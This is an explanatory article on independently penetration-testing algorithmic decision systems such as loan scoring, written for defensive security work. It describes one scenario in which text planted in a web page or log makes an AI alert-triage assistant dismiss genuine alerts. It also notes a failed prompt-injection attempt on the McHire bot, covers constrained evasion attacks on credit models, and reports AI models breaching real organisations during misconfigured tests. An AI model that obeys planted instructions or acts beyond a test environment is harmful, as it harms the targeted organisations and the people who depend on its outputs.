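# Independent penetration testing of algorithmic decision systems before deployment and after changes

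## Algorithmic decision systems and ordinary penetration testing

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people. Banks use such systems to approve loans, employers to rank job applicants, insurers to flag suspect claims and public agencies to set benefits. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to defeat a system's security using an attacker's methods. Independent testers do not answer to the organisation that built the system. Testing before deployment can find weaknesses before anyone depends on the system's decisions. Testing after changes matters because some systems retrain their models every few weeks, so the model in use in June may differ from the one tested in March.

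Two organisations usually share responsibility for a system. The developer builds or adapts it, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018* (2025), an analysis of a bill then before the state legislature, uses the same terms. The bill defines an "automated decision system" as a computational process that issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to assist or replace human discretion, and that materially affects people. This definition is too narrow for a security test because it covers only the computation. A refusal of credit also depends on where the data came from, where someone set the cut-off, who reviewed the case and how the appeal went. An attacker can target any of these, so testers need to treat the whole decision process as the system.

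### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 loan applications a year, a little over 1,900 a week. The lender is the deployer, and a software company is the developer. All figures about this system are fictional.

An applicant for an $8,000 loan types her income, job and rent into a web form, uploads three months of bank statements as PDFs, and lets the lender fetch her record from a credit bureau. She writes the form answers herself and could alter the statements before uploading them, but she has much less control over the bureau record, which comes from her past creditors.

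Software turns this material into about 50 features, the values that the scoring model takes as input. It copies some directly, such as years at the current address, and computes others, such as the debt ratio, which is monthly repayments divided by monthly income. Repayments of $1,000 on an income of $2,500 give a ratio of 0.40. A language model reads the bank statements and fills in more values, such as the average salary paid in and the number of bounced payments.

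The scoring model computes *p = f(x)*, an estimate of the probability that an applicant with features *x* will default. The system approves the loan if *p* is below a cut-off, which the lender has set at 10% to balance lost business against bad debt. This applicant scores 12%, so the system refuses her. With a cut-off of 15%, the same model would have led to approval, so anyone who can edit that setting can change many decisions without changing the model.

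Human review comes next, but only for refusals. A member of staff looks at the score, the features and the statements, and can overturn the refusal. If the score had been 9%, the lender would have paid out without anyone opening the file. The review therefore protects applicants against wrongful refusals but does not catch the wrongful approvals that fraudsters seek.

If the reviewer upholds the refusal, the lender explains the main reasons to the applicant, here her debt ratio and two bounced payments, and she can correct her data or appeal. The California bill would write similar rights into law, giving people 30 days to correct personal information or appeal and the deployer another 30 days to correct a wrong outcome. Explanations and appeals open the system a little further to outsiders, since applicants learn what counted against them and can submit new documents.

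Every week the developer retrains the scoring model on loans that borrowers have since repaid or defaulted on. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, so an error in the records becomes an error in the model. The lender also never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so each new version is trained only on applicants whom an earlier version or a reviewer approved.

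The invented system uses two different kinds of model. The scoring model is what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls predictive AI, which developers train on a small, specific dataset. Here, that dataset is a table with one row for each past loan. The model takes 50 values in fixed positions and returns one number. The language model is generative AI, which developers train on enormous collections of text to produce text. It accepts any words in an uploaded file. The committee says decision systems typically use predictive AI, but in the invented system the language model supplies values to the scoring model. If the language model reads an income of $2,500 as $3,500, the debt ratio drops from 0.40 to about 0.29, and the scoring model uses the wrong ratio even though it is working correctly.

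### How a penetration test runs

*CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines a penetration test as a way to gain assurance in an IT system by trying to breach it with an adversary's tools and techniques. NIST, the US standards institute, divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008).

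During planning, before any attacks begin, the client and the testers agree on the scope, the goals and the rules of engagement. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for businesses that handle payment cards, suggests that the rules cover the hours of testing, how far testers may exploit a weakness, what they do with sensitive data they come across, and what result counts as success. For the invented lender, one difficult question would be whether testers may submit fictitious applications to the live system or must work on a copy. A copy protects real applicants' data, but NIST warns that copies usually differ from the live system in ways that can make testers miss vulnerabilities.

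The lender would also have to get consent from its suppliers. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, a page of the UK government's service manual, requires explicit consent before a team reviews a third party's software. For the lender, that third party might be the company that hosts the language model. The page also calls for a scope that goes beyond software, and describes an attacker who persuades a contact centre to change a customer's email address and then uses the forgotten-password function to get into the account.

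In discovery, or reconnaissance, testers find out which machines and services an outsider can reach, which software versions are running, and who works at the organization. They compare what they find with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience, then attack. The first successful attack often doesn't give them full control, so they return to discovery from their new position to look for the next step. NIST observes that most tests involve looking for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one. Testers typically find insecure default settings and form fields that pass an attacker's commands to the database.

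The testers' report describes each weakness, rates its risk and advises on repair. Once the organisation has repaired the weaknesses, the testers try the same attacks again. The PCI Security Standards Council cautions that a flaw in one part of an application often points to a development habit that has produced the same flaw elsewhere, so the organisation should look beyond the instance in the report.

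Tests also differ in how much the testers know at the start. In a black-box test, they receive no information about the system's internals. For the invented lender, they would have only the public application form and whatever they could find out for themselves. Grey-box testers receive partial information, perhaps a reviewer's login and a description of the lender's internal interfaces. White-box testers receive full details, including network diagrams, source code and the scoring model itself. More knowledge saves time and lets testers cover more of the system, but it makes the test somewhat less realistic.

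The choice of where testers start is separate from how much they know about the system. NIST distinguishes outsider scenarios, in which testers attack from the internet, from insider scenarios, in which they start behind the firewall, for example with an ordinary employee's access. A white-box tester with the full source code can still attack through the public website.

### Scans, validation and bias audits

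A lender may already pay for several other checks, which are easy to confuse. The first two rows below follow the PCI Security Standards Council's comparison. The findings are invented.

| Check | Question | Method | Possible finding in the invented loan system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Does the system appear to contain known technical weaknesses? | Mostly automated, seconds to minutes per machine | The web server runs outdated software |
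| Penetration test | Can an attacker use a weakness, and to reach what? | Mostly manual, days or weeks | An applicant's login opens other people's bank statements |
| Model validation | How accurate are the predictions? | Comparison of predictions with known outcomes | Borrowers with a score of 8% default twice as often as predicted |
| Bias audit | Do results differ between protected groups? | Comparison of decisions across groups | Two groups with similar repayment records have very different approval rates |

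Validation uses records of past applicants, most of whom were not trying to deceive anyone, so a model can be highly accurate on those records and still have a weakness that only a deliberate attacker would look for. The database behind an accurate and even-handed model can also be unsecured, and a well-defended system may still score people badly. The California bill concentrates on the last two rows of the table. It would require developers to document expected accuracy and reliability, along with any likely disparate impact, meaning a differential effect on people who share a protected characteristic. Developers would also need an independent auditor to assess their compliance. The committee's summary of these duties does not include a requirement to test the system by attacking it.

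In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue that the special contribution of a penetration test is the kind of evidence it produces. A good finding shows the path a particular attacker could take from a weakness to a consequence, in enough detail for the defenders to repeat the attack. They want to keep that standard of evidence while widening the definition of penetration to include cases where an attacker gets the system to make a wrong decision without breaking in.

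A penetration test finds some of a system's weaknesses, not all of them. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a reference page for software testers, compares it to a financial audit, where the finance team keeps the books day to day and outsiders check whether the team's processes are sufficient. On this view, an organisation that leaves the search for flaws to its penetration testers misunderstands the purpose of the test.

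### The McHire flaw

A 2025 case shows how much damage an ordinary flaw around an automated system can do. On McHire, a hiring platform that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use, applicants chat with Olivia, a Paradox.ai bot that collects their contact details and shift preferences and gives them a personality test. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours on the platform and published their account, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on ian.sh.

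They applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia, putting instructions in their messages that they hoped the bot would follow. This failed; the bot seemed limited to preset responses. They then found a small link for Paradox.ai staff on the restaurant owners' login page and entered "123456" as both username and password. That made them administrators of a test restaurant.

From there they looked at a test application of their own and noticed a request to an internal API, an interface through which programs exchange data. The request fetched an applicant's record by its number, and theirs was about 64,185,742. They lowered the number and received a stranger's details. The server returned any requested record without checking whether the requester had a right to it, a flaw called an insecure direct object reference (the IDOR of their title). The records held names, email addresses,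 phone numbers, the history of each application and a token for logging in as the applicant.

Carroll and Curry said they could have retrieved the data of more than 64 million applicants. They did not download and count the records. The figure matches the running number on their own test application, so they probably inferred it from the numbering. Paradox.ai replied in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the records were chat interactions, not job applications, and that most of them contained no personal information. The researchers had downloaded seven, five of which included a candidate's details. The company also wrote that the flaw affected one client and exposed no Social Security numbers, and that nobody else had used the test account, which had been idle since 2019. Communications of the ACM reported that McDonald's also called the effect limited because the researchers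 had viewed only five records.

The researchers described what data an attacker could have reached and the companies described what somebody took, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. A penetration test is meant to find what an attacker could reach, though if Paradox.ai is right about the empty records, well under 64 million people were at risk. The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' first message, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had resolved both issues.

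Paradox.ai commissioned penetration tests every year but admitted that none of them had found the problem. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that the company had also announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits against ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, two widely used security standards. Paradox.ai explained that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at that time. Krebs on Security also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device in June 2025. The developer had at some point reused one of them, a seven-digit password, across the accounts of several large clients. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked.

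The case is an argument for ordinary penetration testing and a warning about how companies buy it. Carroll and Curry had no inside knowledge and got in through a lucky guess, which a paid tester should not have to depend on. Ten years earlier, the PCI Security Standards Council had advised clients to give testers credentials for the different roles in an application, and to test an API separately from the website in front of it. A tester with a restaurant owner's login and the API in scope could easily have seen the applicant number. Paradox.ai did not disclose in its update what its testers could access, so it is unclear whether the scope or the testers' work was at fault.

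Decision systems depend on the same parts as other software. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list APIs, credentials, cloud services and data stores, and add the repositories that hold the models. In the invented loan system, a flaw that let anyone change a record number would expose other applicants' bank statements. A forgotten administrator account could do more harm if whoever found it could use it to raise the cut-off, overturn refusals, or mark defaulted loans as repaid in time for the weekly retraining.

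## What counts as breaking a decision system

Allahbakhsh and colleagues define penetration as "the feasible induction of AI-governed behavior" that violates at least one operational objective under an explicit threat model. This definition covers obvious break-ins, such as an attacker finding a forgotten administrator account and raising a lender's cut-off. It also covers an applicant who gets a loan the lender meant to refuse by changing the salary on her bank statements before uploading them, even though she has not broken into a server, guessed a password or read anyone else's file.

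An operational objective is a testable outcome that the system must preserve under attack, such as approving no loan on the basis of falsified income. AI-governed behaviour is anything the system does that a learned model materially shapes, from the score to the payout that follows. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they can reach or change, and what they want. It also determines which attacks count as feasible. Rewriting the scoring model's weights is feasible if the assumed attacker can get into the repository that holds them, but not if the attacker is an applicant with a web browser.

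The definition still includes server compromise as one of several routes, and according to the paper it will remain the most important one in many systems. A bad loan costs the lender the same whether the attacker raised the cut-off or forged a statement.

An ordinary model error does not count as breaking a decision system. If the language model misreads a blurred but genuine statement and the system approves the loan, the lender has a quality problem, since nobody induced the mistake. Noisy inputs, too little training data and applicants unlike those in the records can all cause such errors. Bias that nobody provoked does not count either. It may do more damage than any fraudster, but it is a matter for a bias audit. However, if a tester shows that an applicant can blur her statement on purpose and reliably get the same misreading, the error becomes a finding.

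The EU AI Act also separates faults from attacks for high-risk systems. *Article 15* covers errors, faults and biased feedback loops in paragraph 4, and unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its vulnerabilities in paragraph 5. *Recital 76*, in the Act's preamble, adds "behaviour" to a similar list. It is unclear whether an applicant invited by the lender to upload documents is an unauthorised third party, although paragraph 5 does mention inputs designed to make a model err. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, so a tester should not treat them as a finished standard.

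### Six steps, applied to the loan system

Allahbakhsh and colleagues start with the system's purpose and work backwards, whereas a conventional test often starts with machines and exposed services. All figures below are again invented.

The lender first writes down its objectives in a form that a tester can check, such as "the system approves no loan on falsified income" or, for staff, "nobody overturns a refusal without opening the file". "The model should be reliable" is too vague. A lender that already writes off some fraud may find "no loan" unrealistic and instead set a threshold, such as sending at least 95% of applications with altered statements to a reviewer. One approved forgery breaks the absolute rule, but testers need many attempts to check the threshold.

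The next step is to map the behaviours that each objective depends on. For falsified income, these are the salary that the language model extracts, the score, the automatic approval and, after a refusal, the decision of a reviewer who sees the score. The map shows where a small error has a large effect and where it has none. An applicant with a score of 12% needs to lower it by only a little over two points to get her loan, while an applicant with a score of 30% could forge the same salary and still be sent to a reviewer.

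In the third step, testers list the influence surfaces (the points where an attacker can affect those behaviours) and note who can reach each one. An applicant controls the form, the statements and anything she submits on appeal. A reviewer can overturn refusals, and staff who record repayments can affect next week's model. The company that hosts the language model could change how the model reads statements without entering the lender's network. An attacker can also act indirectly by leaving material where a model will read it later. For example, someone who sends an applicant a small bank transfer may be able to choose the words that appear beside it on her statement.

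Then the testers turn the objectives into failure criteria. They might decide that the system fails if it approves a loan using an income more than 5% above the true figure, when it would have refused the loan at the true figure. They also grade failures by severity: a misreading that leaves the refusal in place is minor, one that misleads a reviewer who can still reverse the decision is worse, and one that releases $8,000 is serious. Setting these criteria before testing prevents testers from later presenting any odd output as a successful attack.

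The fifth step is to run scenarios. The paper's example is an AI assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security team. An outsider without a login plants text in something the assistant will read, such as a web page or a log entry. The text contains instructions for automated systems to treat the alert as a false alarm. The testers first give the assistant the alert without the planted text, to confirm that it passes the alert to a human analyst. They then add the text and repeat the test several times, since the assistant's answers may vary.

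For the lender, the baseline is the applicant's genuine file, which scores 12% and leads to a refusal. The tester changes her monthly salary from $2,500 to $3,500 on the form and on all three statements, and changes nothing else. If the system now approves the loan on repeated runs, the false salary is the likely cause. Without the baseline, the tester couldn't rule out that she would have got the loan anyway.

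The final step is the report, which has to connect the attacker's action to its consequence. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject "the model was fooled" as too vague. They list nine elements that a report needs at minimum, which the lender's testers could fill in as follows.

| Element | Entry in the invented finding |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An applicant with no inside access who can edit her own documents and wants a loan she does not qualify for |
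| Operational objective | The system approves no loan on falsified income |
| Influence surface | The income field and the uploaded bank statements |
| Adversarial scenario | The tester raises the monthly salary from $2,500 to $3,500 on the form and three statements |
| Induced behaviour | The language model extracts $3,500, the debt ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.29 and the score from 12% to 9% |
| Objective violation | The system approves the loan and no reviewer opens the file |
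| Reproducibility evidence | 18 approvals in 20 runs, against none in 20 with the genuine file; versions of both models and the cut-off on record |
| Operational impact | Up to $8,000 lost per loan, open to anyone who can edit a PDF |
| Remediation guidance | Confirm income with the bank or employer; until then, review approvals that rest on uploaded statements |

When a person takes part in the decision, the report should also describe how the model's output shaped that person's judgement. A reviewer who sees a low score first may read the statements less sceptically.

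The paper distinguishes five outcomes of a test. The finding in the table would be a confirmed penetration. If the forgery worked only when the credit bureau was offline and the system fell back on the statements, the penetration would be conditional, and the lender might fix it by changing that setting. If the false salary moved a score from 30% to 24% but the refusal stood, the testers would report behavioural susceptibility, which means that an attacker can steer the system but has not yet made it violate an objective. With weekly retraining, that result is worth rechecking, because a later version might weigh income more heavily. The blurred statement would be a non-security model failure. The fifth outcome, no observed penetration, covers only the scenarios that the testers tried.

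### OWASP's eight steps

*AI security testing*, published by the software security foundation OWASP, gives a more widely usable checklist of eight steps: define objectives and scope, understand the system, identify threats, develop attack scenarios, execute the tests, assess the risks, prioritise and mitigate them, and retest after the repair. The first five overlap heavily with the workflow above, but the last two go further, since Allahbakhsh and colleagues stop at a report with advice on repair.

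The two approaches differ more in how they reach a verdict. In OWASP's procedure for prompt injection, a system fails if the harm is too severe for the organisation to accept, given how likely the attack is. The organisation makes much of that judgement after seeing the results, so a lender facing an expensive repair may decide to tolerate more harm. Writing down an objective before the test leaves less room for this. However, OWASP's approach gives a lender a way to rank findings that all violate the same objective.

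OWASP also recommends "positive testing", which means checking that the system still behaves correctly when nobody is attacking it. A lender could stop every forged statement by sending every application to a reviewer, or by refusing everyone whose PDF looks unusual, but either approach would harm honest applicants. For systems built around AI agents, which carry out several steps and use software tools on their own, OWASP tells testers to report the threats they did not test as findings. The lender should ask for the same, because readers could otherwise take a report that covers forged statements but omits the appeals process as evidence that the whole system is secure.

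### Objections to the definition

Penetration testers were looking for misuse of legitimate functions long before language models were used in loan applications. OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, from an older edition of its guide for web applications, describes a shopper who goes back to the order summary and lowers a price before paying, and another who collects loyalty points for a purchase and then cancels it. Neither shopper needs to take over a server. Version 4.2 of the guide, OWASP's *WSTG*, still lists tests for skipped steps and misuse of an application. The contrast with conventional testing is therefore smaller than the paper's title suggests. Learned models differ because nobody wrote down the rule being broken. No line in the scoring model states how much a forged salary may lower a score, whereas a developer can point to the line of code that should have checked the shopper's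 price.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues have not tested their proposal either. The alert-sorting assistant is a worked example, not a real system, and has no measured success rates. An experiment could show whether two teams testing the same system agree on which of the five outcomes they found, though it could not prove a definition right. Until someone tries this, the categories are only a sensible way to write reports.

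A literal reading of the definition also leaves out some ordinary breaches. The McHire flaw exposed applicants' records without changing anything the hiring bot did, so it involved no AI-governed behaviour. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say their definition includes conventional penetration as a special case, and they clearly intend to include such flaws, but their wording does not quite cover them. The lender can solve this by adding an objective that no applicant can read another's file, and by counting any violation as a break whether or not a model was involved.

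The dependence on the deployer's objectives is harder to fix. If the lender lists only objectives about fraud, a tester who finds a way to get honest applicants refused has nothing to measure the result against. The same attack would be a confirmed penetration under one list and mere susceptibility under another. The paper acknowledges that objectives are hard to specify and partly a matter of values, and leaves the problem to future research. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) has the host organisation define the scope and desired outcomes, while the testers contribute their experience. That is normal practice in security, where the client usually bears the loss, but much of the loss from a decision system can fall on applicants, who take no part in planning the test. At the least, testers should be free to propose objectives and to list in the report any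 that the lender rejected.

Some people would call all of this red teaming. OWASP treats its AI security tests as part of red teaming and at first equates "pentesting" with conventional tests, but its advice on penetration testing of AI agents also covers prompt injection. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of red teaming. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outside testing firms described it as simulating an adversary to find technical risks, whereas a risk manager described it as testing in advance to keep an AI from producing harmful content. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the main aim in practice is to cover a system's entire "harm surface". This is broader than showing that a particular attacker can violate a particular objective, and it gives the tester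 no obvious point at which the system has failed.

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of the older security discipline. In their review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones, none of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported pre-engagement planning or a scan for ordinary vulnerabilities. The split is striking, though published papers may be a poor guide to what commercial testers do. Opponents reply that AI differs in kind from other software, and that security habits could impose the wrong structure while the field is changing fast. The case for joining the two is strong for a loan system, because a fraudster will use whichever is easier, a forged PDF or a weak password. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count a red-team exercise as a penetration finding once it shows a feasible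 path and a violated objective. The lender's contract should require both, whether the work is called red teaming or penetration testing.

### Unfairness that an attacker can trigger

Someone with access to a lender's repayment records could mark repaid loans from one district as defaults. After the next retraining, the lender's model would refuse more applicants from that district. A bias audit might pick up the gap, but the auditors would probably look for its cause in the data or the design and would have no reason to suspect sabotage.

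This counts as penetration under the definition if the lender has a suitable objective. The objective could require that nobody outside the model team can widen the gap in approval rates between two groups with similar repayment histories by more than two percentage points. The testers would measure the gap before and after the attack, so that they do not count an existing gap as their result.

It seems better to include fairness in the penetration test and consult specialists than to leave it out. Without it, the test would cover attacks that lose the lender money but miss those that harm applicants. The case for leaving it out is that penetration testers seldom have the expertise to choose a measure of fairness, and the lender may not hold the data on protected groups that they would need. Sinha and colleagues note that conventional red teams mainly deal with harm to organisations, and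 advise teams that take on social harms to consult specialists. The bias audit should still deal with unfairness that arises without an attacker.

Some attacks exploit a bias already in the system. If the model rates applicants from wealthy postcodes too highly, a fraudster can claim to live in one. Testers should include the false-address attack in the penetration report and refer the underlying bias to the auditors.

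### Testing without harming applicants

Testers should run most attacks on a copy of the system. For prompt injection, OWASP advises testers to use the same model versions, prompts, permissions and configuration as in production, and to send attacks through the system's own interface so that its filters apply. The lender's copy would need the current week's scoring model and the 10% cut-off, because with a 15% cut-off it would approve forgeries that the live system refuses.

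A copy that can still reach the outside world is dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The lender's testers should therefore check that the copy is isolated before they attack it. They should try to make it send a payment, a letter and a credit bureau enquiry, using harmless dummy details, and confirm that none of them gets out.

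Some questions require testing on the live system, such as whether reviewers notice a forged statement on a busy afternoon. EU rules require certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, which imitate a firm's likely attackers and target its live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) warns that such tests can crash systems and cause the loss, modification or disclosure of data. It restricts them to firms for which the risk is justified, and requires at least 12 weeks for the active phase. A lender can learn a good deal about whether its copy of the system behaves like the original from a handful of live applications.

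Those applications should come from synthetic applicants, invented people with invented documents. A credit bureau has no record of an invented person, so the testers need a dummy record from the bureau or a volunteer who agrees to an enquiry on their own record. Synthetic applicants can harm real ones. If the system approves a test loan and nobody repays it, the lender's records may eventually show a default, and the weekly retraining would make the model rate real people with similar features as riskier. Two hundred test applications in one week would also make up almost a tenth of the applications the lender received.

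Forging bank statements to obtain a loan is normally a crime, so the testers need written authority before they start. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the authorisation to specify which behaviours testers may challenge as well as which machines they may attack. The lender's authorisation would cover whether testers may forge documents, plant instructions for the language model, alter training records on the copy or try to deceive reviewers. Sinha and colleagues add that the host should give reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and that both sides should agree on who discloses what, and when. The level of access that outside testers need is negotiated separately.

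Someone at the lender must also be able to stop the test. The European Commission's rules give this kind of responsibility to a small control team with senior members, and keep the test secret from other staff, who would otherwise be more alert. In the loan system, the control team would hold the only list of synthetic applicants and block their payouts at the last stage. It would stop the test if a payment got past that block, if a real applicant's data appeared in the testers' results, if genuine applications began to queue, or if anyone lost track of which files were fake.

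The lender starts the clean-up from the same list. It removes the synthetic applications from its live database and its training data, asks the bureau to delete any test enquiries, closes the testers' accounts and restores every setting they changed. The testers keep their evidence separately because they will need it for the retest. Before the next weekly model goes live, the developer should search its training table for every name on the list.

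## Manipulating the inputs of a scoring model

The hypothetical applicant who raised her stated salary from $2,500 to $3,500 carried out an evasion attack by changing the input to a finished model so that it decided wrongly. Testers can look for such attacks by hand, one forged document at a time, but a model with 50 features allows far too many combinations, so researchers use a computer to search for them. Many of the records it finds could never belong to a real person, and much of the research since 2020 addresses that problem.

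### The smallest change that flips a decision

Much of the early research on evasion dealt with images. An attacker can alter thousands of pixels slightly and independently of each other, and a person still sees the same picture. A loan application is tabular data, a row of values with separate meanings, and some of the values depend on others. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, set out the attack on such a row as an optimisation problem. The tester starts from a genuine record *x₀* that the model rightly refuses, and looks for a record *x* that meets four conditions:

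- *x* lies as close to *x₀* as possible;
- the decision flips, which for the invented lender means *f(x)* < 0.10;
- *x* obeys every domain constraint, a rule that real inputs always obey;
- *x* differs from *x₀* only in mutable features, the values that the attacker can change.

Testers usually measure closeness by Euclidean distance. They scale the features to comparable ranges, then take the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two records in each feature. The first two conditions alone describe the classic attack on an image classifier.

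*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts the rules into four types. Immutability rules list the features that the attacker cannot change. Boundary rules limit a feature's values, for example by ruling out negative income. Type rules require, for example, that the number of dependants be a whole number. Relationship rules link features, such as the debt ratio to income and repayments. A rule can also refer to a feature's original value, so testers can specify that an applicant's number of past loans may rise but not fall.

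The table shows how these rules apply to the invented applicant. Her income data comes from the form and the bank statements, and her repayment data comes from the credit bureau.

| Record | Monthly income | Monthly repayments | Debt ratio | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | $2,500 | $1,000 | 0.40 | 12% | Refused |
| Only the ratio changed | $2,500 | $1,000 | 0.31 | 9.8% | Approved, but impossible |
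| Income changed | $3,200 | $1,000 | 0.31 | 9.7% | Approved and valid |
| Repayments changed | $2,500 | $780 | 0.31 | 9.8% | Approved, but out of her reach |

Nobody can have the second record, because $1,000 divided by $2,500 is 0.40. The lender's software computes the ratio itself, so the applicant cannot enter 0.31. An unconstrained search for the smallest change would still select this record. Suppose the testers scale income by dividing it by $10,000. Raising the income by $700 then moves the record by 0.07 in income and by about 0.09 in the ratio, a total distance of about 0.11. Changing the ratio alone moves it by only 0.09.

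The arithmetic in the last row is correct, but the applicant cannot edit the bureau's data. Someone who works at the bureau might be able to, and the row would be a valid attack under a threat model that includes such an insider. Testers therefore need a separate list of mutable features for each attacker they consider.

The search must also let computed features, such as an applicant's debt ratio, change with the inputs they are computed from. Even a careful tester might mark the ratio as immutable because the applicant cannot enter it directly. Every change of income would then break the rule that links the two, and the search would wrongly report that a forged salary cannot work.

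### The overdraft system at BGL BNP Paribas

Ghamizi and colleagues tested this with BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. When a payment would have overdrawn a customer's account, the bank's software either approved the overdraft or recommended refusal. Staff reviewed only the recommended refusals, as they do at the invented lender. The system had handled more than 400,000 requests in 30 months.

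Each request was a row of 46 features drawn from about a dozen sources. The researchers treated 16 features as mutable and 30 as immutable. The bank kept the real features secret, but the paper uses a customer's risk rating, which only the bank can set, as a stand-in example of an immutable one. The model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It had 500 trees, each applying up to eight tests in a row. It was trained on 275,000 requests and correctly classified 80% of the other 125,000.

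The researchers assumed that the attacker was a third party who could alter both the requested amounts and the customers' profiles, which is more than an ordinary customer can do. They ran the attacks offline on past requests, starting with three standard methods that ignore domain constraints. One method, built for decision trees, changes whatever values are needed to send a record down a different branch in one tree after another until the forest's decision flips. The other two, PGD and CW2, need a gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature would change the model's output. The forest has no usable gradient because its trees are made of yes-or-no questions, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked that network instead.

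| Attack | Starting records | Decision flipped | Flipped with a valid record | Valid and over 1,000 currency units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree attack | All correctly judged test requests | 74.86% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD on the imitation | Same | 17.30% | 0% | 0% |
| CW2 on the imitation | Same | 80.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Tree attack adapted to the constraints | 4,000 rightly refused requests | 25.85% | 0% | 0% |
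| Search guided only by the constraints | Same | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |
| CoEvA2 | Same | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |

The tree attack flipped the model's decision three times out of four, but none of the resulting records could exist, so a tester who reported only the flips would have misled the bank. An adapted version of the attack left the immutable features alone and tried to update the values that depended on others, but it produced no valid record that the model misjudged.

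The last row is the researchers' own method, CoEvA2, a genetic algorithm. It makes 40 copies of a refused request and fills in the 16 mutable features at random. Then it gives each copy a score, where lower is better:

*score = 2 × f₁ + 1 × f₂ + 100 × f₃ + 1,000 × f₄*

Here *f₁* is the model's probability for the correct decision, *f₂* is the distance from the genuine request, *f₃* is one divided by the overdraft amount, and *f₄* measures how badly the copy breaks the constraints. The algorithm compares copies in pairs and discards the worse of each pair. It mixes the values of the remaining copies to produce new ones, changes a few of those values at random, and repeats the process for 10,000 rounds. Copies that break a constraint may survive for a while, because changing one valid record into another can produce invalid records along the way. Running the search on 4,000 requests took about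 24 days.

The results depend heavily on the weights. Without the distance term, the search flipped the decision for 31.18% of the requests but produced no valid record, apparently because the copies differed too much from real data. Without the amount term, every starting request led to a valid record and the decision flipped for 18.79%, but no overdraft exceeded 1,000 currency units. A test that aims only to change the decision may therefore find weaknesses that nobody would bother to exploit.

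The paper also reports more than 13,000 valid attack records, but they come from only about 340 of the 4,000 requests. With 40 copies per search, those requests could have yielded at most about 13,600 records. The count therefore reflects the size of the search population more than the bank's exposure, and the 8.45% success rate is the more useful figure. That rate also depends on the search, which Ghamizi and colleagues ran once per request, and they expect that more time might find more attacks. After they retrained the forest on successful attacks, the same search found none from 4,000 new starting requests, though this result applies only to this search with these settings.

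### Stronger attacks on public loan data

The bank's data are private, so other researchers cannot repeat its test, and most later work uses records made public by Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender. Simonetto and colleagues built the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) for these data and three other tasks. It has two stages. The first, CAPGD, starts from both the genuine record and a random point nearby. It follows the gradient in steps, recomputes after each step any value that a rule defines from others, and halves the step size when progress stalls. If CAPGD fails, CAA runs a slower genetic search developed from the bank project.

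The attack targeted five neural networks with different designs. The table shows the share of bad loans that each model refused, first without an attack and then under three attacks of increasing strength. CPGD is an older gradient attack that also accounts for the constraints.

| Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
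| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

A tester who used only CPGD would have declared all five models safe. A report that a model resisted attack is of little use to a lender unless it includes the attack and its settings. Ordinary accuracy also didn't indicate which models would resist attack. The five models' accuracy differed by about three percentage points without an attack and by more than 50 under CAA, and the model with the lowest ordinary accuracy was the most robust.

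*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended the comparison to more than 200 models and five tasks: credit scoring, phishing, malware, botnets and survival in intensive care. For models with standard training, it found no relation between resistance to unconstrained attacks and resistance to attacks that respect the constraints. Unconstrained tests are therefore a poor substitute for constrained ones, even for ranking models. CAA processed 1,000 loans in 10 to 83 seconds, depending on the model, whereas the search at the bank took almost nine minutes per request. The comparison is rough because the models, hardware and search lengths differed, but a lender that retrains every week could easily fit in an attack lasting a minute or two. *TabularBench* does not include adaptive attacks (those designed around a particular defence), so its figures may overstate how well defended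 models resist attack.

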